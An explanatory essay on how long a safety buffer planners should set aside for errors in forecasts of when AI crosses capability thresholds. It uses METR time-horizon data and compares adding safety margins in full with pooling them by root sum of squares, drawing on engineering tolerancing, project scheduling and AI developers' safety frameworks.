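# Adding or pooling timing buffers for errors in AI capability forecasts

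## Timing buffers and the errors they cover

A timing buffer is time that a planner, such as a company building advanced AI or a government overseeing one, sets aside in case AI reaches a dangerous level of ability sooner than forecast. Some safeguards, such as protection against model theft, can take months or years to build, and finishing them after the danger arrives leaves a period without that protection.

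Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). These thresholds are levels of AI ability at which specified safeguards should be in place.

It can be hard to tell when a model will cross such a threshold, or even whether one already has. In autumn 2026 Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own policy. The threshold is met when AI progress reaches twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own research work plausibly explains the speed-up. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared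 the policy with that assessment and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. If Cotra is right, a safeguard that takes a year to build and was begun on the day of the filing will be at least a year late.

### The latest start date

The planning problem comes down to one subtraction:

latest start date = central forecast − build time − timing buffer

The central forecast is the date by which the planner thinks a model is as likely as not to have crossed the threshold, with no caution added. The lead time is the build time plus the timing buffer. Suppose the central forecast is January 2030 and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. Work must start by April 2028 with a 9-month buffer, or by October 2027 with a 15-month buffer.

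A planner who sets no buffer will be late half the time, because the central forecast is a midpoint. The buffer exists to bring that figure down. What remains is the miss probability: the chance that the crossing comes so early that it uses up the whole buffer. (A building project can also overrun. The arithmetic here takes the build time as known.)

The buffer only needs to cover crossings that come earlier than forecast. If the crossing comes five months before the central forecast, it uses up five months of the buffer. A late crossing uses none of it, and the finished safeguard sits idle for longer, which may waste money but leaves nobody exposed.

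Some proposals define the buffer in terms of capabilities instead of time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), for instance, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that a government-led project must report and those that would make it pause. Someone has to convert such a buffer into months to plan a start date.

### From a measurement error to months

The conversion needs a scale on which AI ability grows at a known pace. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed one, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran each AI model on the same tasks about eight times, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks got longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It measures task difficulty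 rather than the model's working time, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours for the tasks it solves.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which means that they double every so many days. Call that number D. If today's best model has a horizon h and the threshold sits at a horizon H, the crossing is log2(H/h) doublings away, or D × log2(H/h) days. Now suppose the measurement was wrong and the model's true horizon is f times h. Then log2(f) of those doublings have already happened, and the crossing moves earlier by

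shift = D × log2(f)

In January 2026 METR put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at 131 days. If a model is twice as capable as it looked (f = 2), the crossing therefore comes 131 days earlier, or about 4.3 months. A factor of 1.5 brings it forward by 2.5 months, and a factor of 4 by 8.6 months. The threshold H cancels out of the formula, so the shift is the same for near and distant thresholds. The shift is smaller when progress is faster. With a doubling time of 89 days, a factor of 2 brings the crossing forward by only 2.9 months.

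The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long, but there is some evidence against this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold jumps. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take humans longer are barely harder for models. Outside that range, the relation between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line. The best models passed that range some time ago, which makes the conversion more trustworthy for them. But the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it cannot show whether the line stays straight for month-long tasks.

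### Three sources of error

One example can illustrate all three. The threshold is a time horizon of 167 hours, or one month of human work, a milestone to which Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend. The starting point is Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, whose horizon METR put at 320 minutes. Newer models are far more capable, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The threshold is 31 times the starting horizon, which is almost exactly five doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the central forecast falls about 21 months after the starting point.

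Evaluation noise is error in measuring how capable today's models are. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. The top of that range is 2.3 times the central estimate, which would bring the crossing forward by about five months. Much of the noise comes from the choice of tasks, since a suite of about 230 cannot cover every kind of work at every length. The human completion times are also uncertain. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Measurement became noisier as fewer tasks remained that models could not do. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval would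 bring the crossing forward by more than ten months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Input uncertainty is error in projecting the computing power, spending, algorithms and research effort that drive progress. Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought a different input, AI's own research work, probably explained most of the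 speed-up, but cautioned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Unlike an error in the starting point, an error in the pace of progress grows with the distance to the threshold. Over a 21-month forecast, progress at 1.3 times the expected rate would bring the crossing forward by about five months, and progress at twice the expected rate by 10.5 months. Both figures halve for a forecast half as long. A speed-up that planners already know about belongs in the central forecast, while the buffer covers changes that nobody has spotted yet.

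Model error comes from using the wrong rule to turn measurements and inputs into a date. ("Model" here means the forecaster's model, not the AI.) The simplest example is the choice of which years to fit. METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, going from the same 320 minutes to the same 167 hours takes 32, 21 and 14 months. If a planner relied on the 131-day doubling time and the 89-day one was right, the crossing would come seven months earlier than planned.

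The shape of the curve can matter far more than the choice of years. A January 2026 METR piece by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors gives the example of an AI Futures group forecasting model in which growth speeds up over time. Changing a single parameter, for which there is little data, moves the model's forecast for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

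Model error can also make the forecast date too early. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that, at an 80% success rate, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI reports for its own research work. If the threshold refers to real work, a factor of 33 puts the crossing almost 22 months later than the benchmark implies, which would be a very large error but would use up none of the buffer.

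Input uncertainty and model error are hard to separate. The speed-up at Anthropic could count as an input that grew (AI labour) or as a rule that failed (a constant doubling time). A workable test is to suppose that the planner knew today's true capability and every future input. Any error left in the forecast date would be model error.

The cause of a surprise can also be hard to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a measured horizon more than twice as long. At a doubling time of 131 days, that rise should have taken five months. Progress may have sped up, or the measurement may have been too high. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is too wide to tell which.

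### Percentiles, spread, bias and correlation

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a figure below about 15 hours (the 20th percentile) and a one-in-five chance of a figure above about 40 hours (the 80th percentile). By early March Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

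A buffer that reaches back to the 5th percentile of possible crossing dates leaves a 5% chance that the crossing comes even earlier. A published 95% interval leaves 2.5% outside at each end, and only the early end matters to the planner. The five-month buffer taken from the top of the Claude Opus 4.5 interval therefore has a 2.5% chance of being too short. If the errors are roughly normal, a buffer with a 5% chance would be about 4.3 months.

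Normal errors follow a bell curve. The standard deviation measures their spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. About two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and 5% fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below it. A one-sided 5% margin is therefore 1.645 standard deviations wide.

Bias is an error that persists in one direction, so repeating the measurement does not average it out. The longest tasks in METR's suite are probably a little shorter than their listed times, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the strongest models' horizons. METR guessed that a correction might cut those horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A 30% cut would move the crossing about two months later. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, which biases horizons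 the other way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. That would move the crossing roughly one and a half to two and a half months earlier, which is the dangerous direction.

Correlation is the degree to which two errors tend to move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise and fall together, at 0 they have no linear relationship, and at −1 one rises as the other falls. Kwa and colleagues described a case of strong positive correlation, in which a suite that happens to contain easy tasks makes every model's horizon come out too long. They therefore trusted the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler likewise found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every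 variation. The correlations that matter for the size of a buffer are those between evaluation noise, input uncertainty and model error.

### The 4, 4 and 7 month example

Suppose a planner sets a separate margin for each source of error, and expects the error from each source to make a capability arrive earlier than forecast by more than that margin 5% of the time.

| Source of error | Margin | Standard deviation | An error of about that size |
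|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation noise | 4 months | 2.4 months | The best model's true time horizon is nearly twice the measured one |
| Input uncertainty | 4 months | 2.4 months | Progress runs about a quarter faster than forecast |
| Model error | 7 months | 4.3 months | The doubling time is 89 days, where the planner assumed 131 |

The figures are illustrative. The last column uses the 21-month forecast above and shows only that the margins are plausible in size. A planner who had to rely on the Claude Opus 4.6 measurement would want much more than four months for evaluation noise.

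The example also assumes the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero. This is fairly natural for evaluation noise, because these measurement errors multiply the horizon, and the logarithm in the conversion turns them into errors that add or subtract months. The assumption is much weaker for model error, since a range of dates from 2028 to 2050 does not suggest a normal distribution.

The last assumption is that the effects on the date add up, so an error that brings the crossing forward by three months and another that brings it forward by two together bring it forward by five. In practice the effects interact a little, because a given measurement error shifts the date by fewer months when progress is faster.

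Each margin covers its own error 19 times out of 20, but the planner has to choose a single buffer for all three. Adding the margins gives 15 months, and pooling them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 9, though the right total may be neither. Engineers and project schedulers have established rules for this kind of choice, but applying them to AI lead times is largely an argument by analogy.

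## The case for adding every margin in full

Adding the margins is the traditional method in mechanical tolerancing, the branch of engineering that deals with small errors in the size of parts. A factory cannot make every part exactly to size, so the designer gives each dimension a nominal value and a tolerance, the largest permitted distance from that value. The designer then has to work out how far off the finished assembly could be. *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods* (Scholz, 1995), a review written at Boeing, derives this for the worst case.

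### The worst-case rule

Suppose the dimension that matters, A, depends on the part dimensions X₁ to Xₙ in a straight-line way:

A = a₀ + a₁X₁ + … + aₙXₙ

The coefficient aᵢ is the change in A when part i grows by one unit, and Tᵢ is that part's tolerance. To make A as large as possible, set every part with a positive coefficient to its upper limit and every part with a negative coefficient to its lower limit. Either way, part i pushes A up by |aᵢ|Tᵢ. Reversing every choice makes A as small as possible and pushes it down by the same amounts. So A can never differ from its nominal value by more than

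T = Σ|aᵢ|Tᵢ

Two blocks, each 24.8 ± 0.1 mm wide, must fit side by side in a slot 50.0 ± 0.2 mm wide. The gap is the slot width minus the two block widths, so the coefficients are 1, −1 and −1, and the nominal gap is 0.4 mm. The worst-case tolerance on the gap is also 0.4 mm (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1), so the narrowest permitted slot (49.8 mm) just fits the two widest permitted blocks (24.9 mm each). Every other permitted combination fits more loosely.

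If every part is within its tolerance and the assembly can absorb the total T, every assembly will fit "with mathematical certainty", as Scholz put it. The derivation uses no probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether most blocks come out close to 24.8 mm or close to the limits, or whether one badly set machine made both blocks too wide. According to PTC's *Worst-Case Tolerance Analysis*, a help page from an engineering software company, customers often insist on this method for critical mechanical interfaces and spare parts.

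Applying the rule to AI lead times is an analogy. The three margins in the example are already in months, so every coefficient is 1 and the total is 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 months. (If the planner had measured evaluation noise in doublings of the time horizon, its coefficient would be the doubling time, 4.3 months per doubling.) If no error exceeds its margin, the crossing cannot come before the safeguard is finished.

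Adding every margin in full is attractive for AI planning because the planner needs to know little. Pooling the margins by root sum of squares gives a shorter buffer, but it assumes the errors are independent, and there are few past crossings to check that against. An unnoticed speed-up in AI research might throw off both the projection of inputs and the forecasting rule. Adding the margins covers that case without requiring the planner to estimate how likely it is.

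### Limits that nobody enforces

The mathematical certainty depends on inspection. Scholz pointed out that the factory has to check every part, usually with a simple gauge that accepts or rejects it. If some parts go unchecked, an oversized one can reach the assembly.

Forecasters have no such gauge. They learn the full size of a model error only when the crossing happens, and they can't reject an error for being too large. Each margin in the example is only a 95th percentile, so each error exceeds its margin 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three stay within their margins with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, so the condition behind the guarantee fails about one time in seven.

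The buffer itself fails much less often than that. An evaluation error of five months exceeds its margin by one month, but it does no harm if the other two errors leave at least one month of their combined margins unused. Any estimate of how often the errors exceed the full 15 months depends on what the planner is willing to assume.

| Assumption about the errors | Chance that the crossing comes more than 15 months early |
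|---|---|
| No error can exceed its margin | 0 |
| Normal, centred on zero and independent | About 0.3% |
| Normal, centred on zero and perfectly correlated | 5% |
| Each exceeds its margin 5% of the time, and nothing else is known | At most 15% |

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of their total is the square root of 2.4² + 2.4² + 4.3², or about 5.5 months. Fifteen months is 2.74 standard deviations, and a normally distributed error exceeds that in a given direction about 0.3% of the time. If the errors always move together, their standard deviations add up to 9.1 months. Fifteen months is then 1.645 standard deviations, so the chance of exceeding it is the original 5%.

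The last row follows from a simple counting argument. A crossing can come more than 15 months early only if at least one error exceeds its margin, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%. The risk would reach 15% only in the unusual case where no two errors ever exceeded their margins together and any error that did exceed its margin was very large. Still, 15% is the right figure for a planner who wants to assume nothing about distributions or independence. This upper limit on the risk is well above zero, and it holds only if the 5% margins are correct.

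So 15 months is not a true worst case. But if the errors are independent, it is more cautious than it looks, because a planner who accepted a 5% risk from each source has a total risk of 0.3%. Whether the lower risk justifies the extra months depends on how much harm a late safeguard would cause.

A true worst case is hard to define. The true value could lie above even the top of METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. In the most extreme case, the crossing has already happened and no buffer would help. A planner who took "worst case" literally would therefore start every safeguard today, whatever the forecast.

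The 15-month buffer can also put the latest start date in the past. Adding a 12-month build makes the lead time 27 months, so with the 21-month forecast, the latest start date was six months before the planner made the forecast. Engineers face a similar problem. Scholz wrote that worst-case stacking of many parts often requires tolerances too tight to be economical, to guard against a combination that should be extremely rare unless someone picks the worst parts on purpose. But that objection assumes that the parts are combined at random, and forecast errors with a common cause don't combine that way.

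### Why the list of sources matters

When n parts have the same tolerance T and coefficients of 1 or −1, the worst-case total is nT. In Scholz's example, the assembly can absorb 0.004 inches. Four parts could each have a tolerance of 0.001 inches, but eight parts would each need 0.0005 inches.

A machine's design fixes n, but in a forecast n depends on how someone chose to list the errors. Suppose the planner splits evaluation noise into two independent and equally large items, the choice of tasks and the errors in human completion times. Each has a standard deviation of 1.7 months and needs a 5% margin of 2.8 months. Together the two margins add 5.7 months to the buffer, compared with 4 months when evaluation noise was a single item. The buffer grows from 15 to 16.7 months, although the forecast is no more uncertain than before.

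Splitting all three sources this way gives a buffer of about 21 months, as long as the example's forecast. If the planner instead treated the three independent errors as one and set a single 5% margin for the total, the buffer would shrink to 9 months.

The planner could avoid the inflation by dividing the existing 4 months between the two new items. But each item would then exceed its 2-month margin about 12% of the time, which fails the 5% standard for individual sources. If the two items always moved together, 2 months would be the correct 5% margin for each, and the split would not inflate the total.

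Double counting is a serious weakness of adding margins in AI forecasting, because the boundaries between sources of error are loose. A careful planner might list the recent speed-up at Anthropic under both input uncertainty and model error, and so add a margin for it twice. Listing sources more thoroughly therefore makes the buffer longer. Adding also keeps in full any caution that someone has already built into a margin without saying so.

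### Margins in AI safety policies

AI developers and regulators use safety margins, but they mostly set them in terms of capability or computing power. None of the provisions described here contains a rule for combining separate margins.

Anthropic (2023) gave the clearest number in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without improvements in technique. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the level that worried it, so that training could continue during the tests.

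A model that came just short of triggering one test could use four times as much effective compute by the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. That 1.5 had to cover any training during the tests and any error in the tests. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, so 4 × 1.5 = 6 can be read as two margins added in full. Anthropic did not present the calculation that way or divide the 1.5 between training and test error.

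A sixfold buffer in effective compute lasts fewer months when progress is faster. In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates a baseline pace of progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute, made up of three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency. If that increase took a year, a sixfold increase would take almost ten months, or about five at double the rate of progress.

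The 2023 scheme was also closer to factory inspection than any forecast can be, because Anthropic could decide when to stop and test its own models, and it committed to pausing training if a test triggered before the required security measures were in place. The fourfold interval was therefore an enforceable limit, but only for Anthropic's own training runs, and it did not make the forecasts more reliable. The company also promised to forecast each model's capabilities internally before training, but only to inform executives and the board, and it said these forecasts were not hard commitments.

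Even the sixfold buffer proved hard to establish. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough estimates because it could not confidently predict how much room was left with its techniques. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The second version of the policy, published that month, replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect capabilities, and lengthened the time-based testing interval from three months to six.

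Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has no numerical buffer. Anthropic now asks developers for strong arguments that risks are under control, and says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for automated AI research. An earlier threshold would work as a margin, but Anthropic does not say how much earlier it would be.

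Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" no longer looks adequate, Google may test more often or move the threshold. It may also move the threshold if a model triggers the alert but turns out to be far from the critical level. Unlike a fixed number of months, the buffer is meant to adjust to the pace of progress, but the passages that describe it don't include its size or a method for calculating it.

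In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley argued for setting thresholds well below the danger level, because risk estimates are uncertain and tests may not reveal everything a model can do. They gave the example of a threshold halfway to human expert level, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to release.

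"Halfway" could mean very different buffers in months. If it means half of the 167-hour threshold, one doubling remains, which takes 4.3 months at one doubling every 131 days. If it means half the doublings between the starting point and the threshold, about two and a half remain, which takes almost 11 months. Raman and colleagues were not writing about time horizons, so they had no reason to choose between these meanings, but a planner would have to.

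Raman and colleagues also described a statistical option, in which the developer checks that the top of the confidence interval, not just the average, is below the threshold. For Claude Opus 4.5, this amounts to the five-month buffer from the top of METR's interval. The check covers only evaluation noise. They wanted further margins for AI becoming more affordable and accessible and for people becoming more expert in using it, but did not explain how to combine them.

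Many company policies are too vague for the question to arise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks, in versions older than the 2026 ones above. They argued that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Yet eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on quantitative risk thresholds, and seven scored 10% or less on committing to a testing schedule. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful uplift" has no number from which to subtract a margin. In its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that severe risks may take significant lead time to address, but does not discuss how much.

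The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a list of margins. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, companies that sign must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

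- changes in the sources of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or a poor track record for similar assessments
- safeguards that turn out to be less effective than expected, for example because users get around them

The first partly overlaps with input uncertainty in the 4, 4 and 7 month example, and the second closely matches evaluation noise. The third is missing from the example, which assumes that the finished safeguard works.

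The chapter also requires companies to forecast, for each risk with defined tiers, when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. But the chapter does not connect these dates to the safety margin, which concerns whether a risk is acceptable, not when to begin building a safeguard. Companies must give the European Commission's AI Office details of the margins they used. The measure that requires the margin allows them to add the three allowances, pool them or choose a single figure for everything.

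## The case for pooling margins by root sum of squares

Adding every margin in full covers the case where all three errors reach their limits together. If the errors are independent and each exceeds its margin 5% of the time, all three do so about once in 8,000 forecasts. Far more often, one error brings the crossing forward while another pushes it back. Pooling accounts for this partial cancellation, so it gives 9 months instead of 15. Engineers call the method root sum of squares (RSS), or statistical tolerancing.

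### Why the squares add

Take two errors, E₁ and E₂, measured in months and each zero on average. The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation, which here is just the average of the squared error. To find the variance of the total, square the sum:

(E₁ + E₂)² = E₁² + E₂² + 2E₁E₂

Now average each term. The averages of E₁² and E₂² are the two variances. If the errors are independent, the last term averages to zero, because E₂ is still zero on average whatever value E₁ takes. So the variances add, and a third independent error adds its own variance in the same way:

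σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²

This works for errors of any shape, as long as their variances are finite. The step from standard deviations to margins is simplest with normal errors. Each 5% margin is then 1.645 standard deviations wide. The sum of independent normal errors is also normal, so the 5% margin for the total is 1.645 standard deviations too. Multiplying every σ by 1.645 gives the rule for margins:

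M = √(M₁² + M₂² + M₃²)

In the example, M = √(4² + 4² + 7²) = √(16 + 16 + 49) = √81 = 9 months. A 9-month buffer leaves a 5% chance that the crossing comes even earlier, the same risk the planner accepted for each source. Accepting a 10% risk would reduce the buffer to 7 months, while accepting only 1% would increase it to almost 13.

Scholz derives the same rule for machine parts, but with each tolerance equal to three standard deviations, so that only 0.27% of assemblies fall outside the pooled tolerance. The formula works for any number of standard deviations, as long as every margin uses the same number. A margin taken from the top of a 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of being exceeded, so a planner would have to shrink it before pooling it with margins that have a 5% chance.

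Scholz also points out that the formula is Pythagoras's theorem in more dimensions. In a box measuring 4 by 4 by 7, the path along the edges from one corner to the opposite one is 15 long, and the straight line between them is 9.

A 12-month build plus the pooled buffer gives a lead time of 21 months, the same length as the example's forecast. The planner can still meet the target by starting today, but with the 15-month buffer would have had to start six months ago.

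### Long lists and large margins

When n independent errors have equal margins, pooling them gives a total of √n times one margin, while adding them in full gives n times. Pooling makes the total 29% smaller for two equal margins and 50% smaller for four. In Scholz's assembly, which can absorb 0.004 inches, four parts could each have a tolerance of 0.002 inches instead of 0.001, and eight parts could each have 0.0014 inches instead of 0.0005.

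Pooling also stops the buffer from growing when the planner divides the same uncertainty more finely. Two independent halves of evaluation noise, with margins of 2.8 months each, pool to √(2.8² + 2.8²) = 4 months, so the total stays at 9. (Listing the same uncertainty twice still inflates it.)

Squaring the margins gives most of the weight to the largest one, model error, which accounts for 49 of the 81 under the square root, or 60% of the variance.

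| Change to the example | Margins added | Margins pooled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 9 months |
| Remove one 4-month source | 11 | 8.1 |
| Remove model error | 8 | 5.7 |
| Halve one 4-month margin | 13 | 8.3 |
| Halve the model-error margin | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Add a new source with a 2-month margin | 17 | 9.2 |

With pooling, perfect capability tests would therefore shorten the buffer by less than a month, while a forecasting rule with half the error would shorten it by more than two months. Leaving out a small source of error hardly changes the buffer, but underestimating the largest one can leave it far too short. The 7-month margin for model error has the least evidence behind it, and if it should have been 14 months, the pooled buffer would have to be 15 months.

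### What the rule assumes about the errors

Scholz lists the standard assumptions behind statistical tolerancing and warns readers not to take them at face value.

The parts must vary at random in a stable production process. The factory no longer needs to gauge every part, but it must measure a sample to show that the process is stable.

The errors must also be independent. Scholz calls this probably the most essential assumption, because randomness alone doesn't make errors cancel. For example, parts from the same machine may all be slightly too big, and heat tends to make every part expand. When errors tend to move together, the term 2E₁E₂ in the derivation above is positive on average, so the true total is larger than the pooled one.

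Each error must be centred on zero, because bias does not cancel.

Finally, the errors should be roughly normal. Designers often assume this because they have no data on the parts yet. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent contributions is approximately normal, whatever their individual distributions, as long as a few of them don't dominate.

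If part sizes are not normally distributed, engineers can multiply the pooled tolerance by an inflation factor of 3σ/T, where T is the tolerance and σ is the part's actual standard deviation. The factor is 1 for a normal distribution whose tolerance is three standard deviations. For the other distributions, T is the outer limit of the part's possible size.

| Distribution of part sizes | Inflation factor |
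|---|---|
| Normal | 1 |
| Triangular | 1.225 |
| Half a cosine wave | 1.306 |
| Elliptical | 1.5 |
| Uniform (every size within the limits equally likely) | 1.732 |

When the shape differs from part to part, each tolerance gets its own factor before squaring.

A planner can't simply copy these factors. The uniform factor would raise the 9-month buffer to 15.6 months, more than the 15-month sum of the three margins. That makes no sense if the margins are outer limits, because the combined error could never exceed their sum. The factor overshoots because it sets the buffer at three standard deviations of the combined error, which is more than three uniform errors of these sizes can add up to.

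Each error, however, exceeds the planner's margin 5% of the time, so the margins are not outer limits. A uniform error with such a margin can exceed it by at most a ninth, and its standard deviation is only about 5% larger than that of a normal error with the same margin. If all three errors were uniform, the buffer for a 5% risk would be 9.5 months. The shape of the errors therefore matters much less at a 5% risk than the engineering factors suggest, at least when there are no extreme values.

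Extreme values are a bigger problem. Scholz warns that if a few terms dominate the total and are not normal, the total is unlikely to be normal either. In the example, model error dominates the total and is the least likely of the three errors to be normal. Suppose the forecasting rule is exactly right 95% of the time, and the other 5% of the time growth follows a different curve and the crossing comes 20 months early. A 7-month margin for model error would still meet the 5% standard. With the other two errors unchanged, the pooled 9-month buffer would be too short 5.4% of the time and the added 15-month buffer 4.6% of the time. The choice between pooling and adding would hardly matter, because both buffers are shorter than the 20-month error.

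Even in manufacturing, Scholz writes, results are "usually not quite as good as advertised", and more assemblies fail than the formula predicts. The normal approximation is least reliable for very rare events. In Scholz's example, the calculated success rate is 99.73% but the true rate is only 98%, so about seven times as many assemblies would fail as expected. This casts more doubt on the 0.3% risk calculated for the planner's 15-month buffer than on the 5% risk for the 9-month one.

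### Shared buffers in project scheduling

Project schedulers use the same formula to plan for late tasks. A traditional schedule builds safety time into every task. In critical chain scheduling, which Eli Goldratt introduced in a 1997 business novel, the planner removes that safety time and gives each task an estimate it has about a 50% chance of meeting. A single project buffer at the end protects the critical chain, the longest sequence of tasks that must wait for one another or for the same people or machines. A task that runs late uses up some of the buffer, and one that finishes early restores some. Smaller "feeding buffers" protect the points where side chains join the main one.

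Goldratt's rule of thumb sets the project buffer at half the length of the chain. *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling* (Herroelen and Leus, 2000) accepts that the rule is simple but objects that the buffer grows in proportion to the chain. A two-year project could end up with a one-year buffer, and a company that quotes such a late date may lose the contract.

Newbold's root-square method, from 1998, needs two estimates for each task: a safe one, S, which allows for all the likely delays, and a lean one, A, which allows for none. The difference is the task's safety time, D = S − A, and the buffer is

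√(D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²)

Suppose every task has a lean estimate of two months and a safe estimate of four, so that D is two months.

| Tasks in the chain | Length without a buffer | Half-the-chain buffer | Root-square buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 12.6 |

The half rule gives a much longer buffer than root sum of squares for long chains, but a shorter one for chains of fewer than four equal tasks. The AI lead-time example has only three errors. *A Comparison of Buffer Sizing Techniques in the Critical Chain Method* (Slusarczyk, Kuchta and colleagues, 2013) defines Goldratt's buffer as half the total safety time, which is equivalent to the half rule when safe estimates are twice the lean ones. Half of the planner's 15 months is 7.5 months, and under the example's assumptions the crossing would come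 earlier than that buffer allows 8.5% of the time. So the common complaint that the half rule is too cautious does not apply to a forecast with three sources of error.

Root-square buffers may be too short for very long chains. With 40 tasks, the buffer in the table is only 16% of the chain's length, and that percentage keeps falling as the chain grows. *The effect of systemic errors on optimal project buffers* (2005) calls this result damaging, because estimation errors that all the tasks share do not shrink relative to the chain's length.

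Herroelen and Leus also found a mistake in Newbold's reasoning about how much protection the method gives. Newbold assumed that task durations follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late finishes, and that tasks meet their safe estimates about 90% of the time. He therefore took D to be about two standard deviations, which makes each task's standard deviation D/2. Pooling these and making the buffer two standard deviations long gives the formula above, because the twos cancel.

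But Herroelen and Leus calculated that, for a lognormal distribution, the gap between the average and the 90% estimate is typically between 0.05 and 1.5 standard deviations, depending on the spread, so the formula produces a shorter buffer than Newbold intended. If the total is roughly normal, a buffer of two standard deviations is long enough 97.7% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a buffer of 1.5 standard deviations. Tenera (2008), in *Critical chain buffer sizing*, also concluded that the method could produce smaller buffers than expected.

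The planner's 9 months does not depend on Newbold's assumption, because each margin has a stated risk of 5%. But anyone who asks experts for "safe" margins without saying how safe would face the same problem. The root sum of squares would still give a precise-looking number of months, but nobody would know the probability of a miss.

### How the buffers performed in simulations

Herroelen and Leus tested the two rules on the Patterson projects, a standard set of 110 scheduling problems with between 7 and about 50 tasks each. They varied five choices, including the rule for sizing buffers, and simulated each project five times under each of the 32 combinations, for 17,600 runs in total. They drew each task's duration from a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 75% to 125% of the mean. The half rule sometimes made the project buffer far too long, and the advantage of the root-square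 method grew with the number of tasks, as the √n formula predicts.

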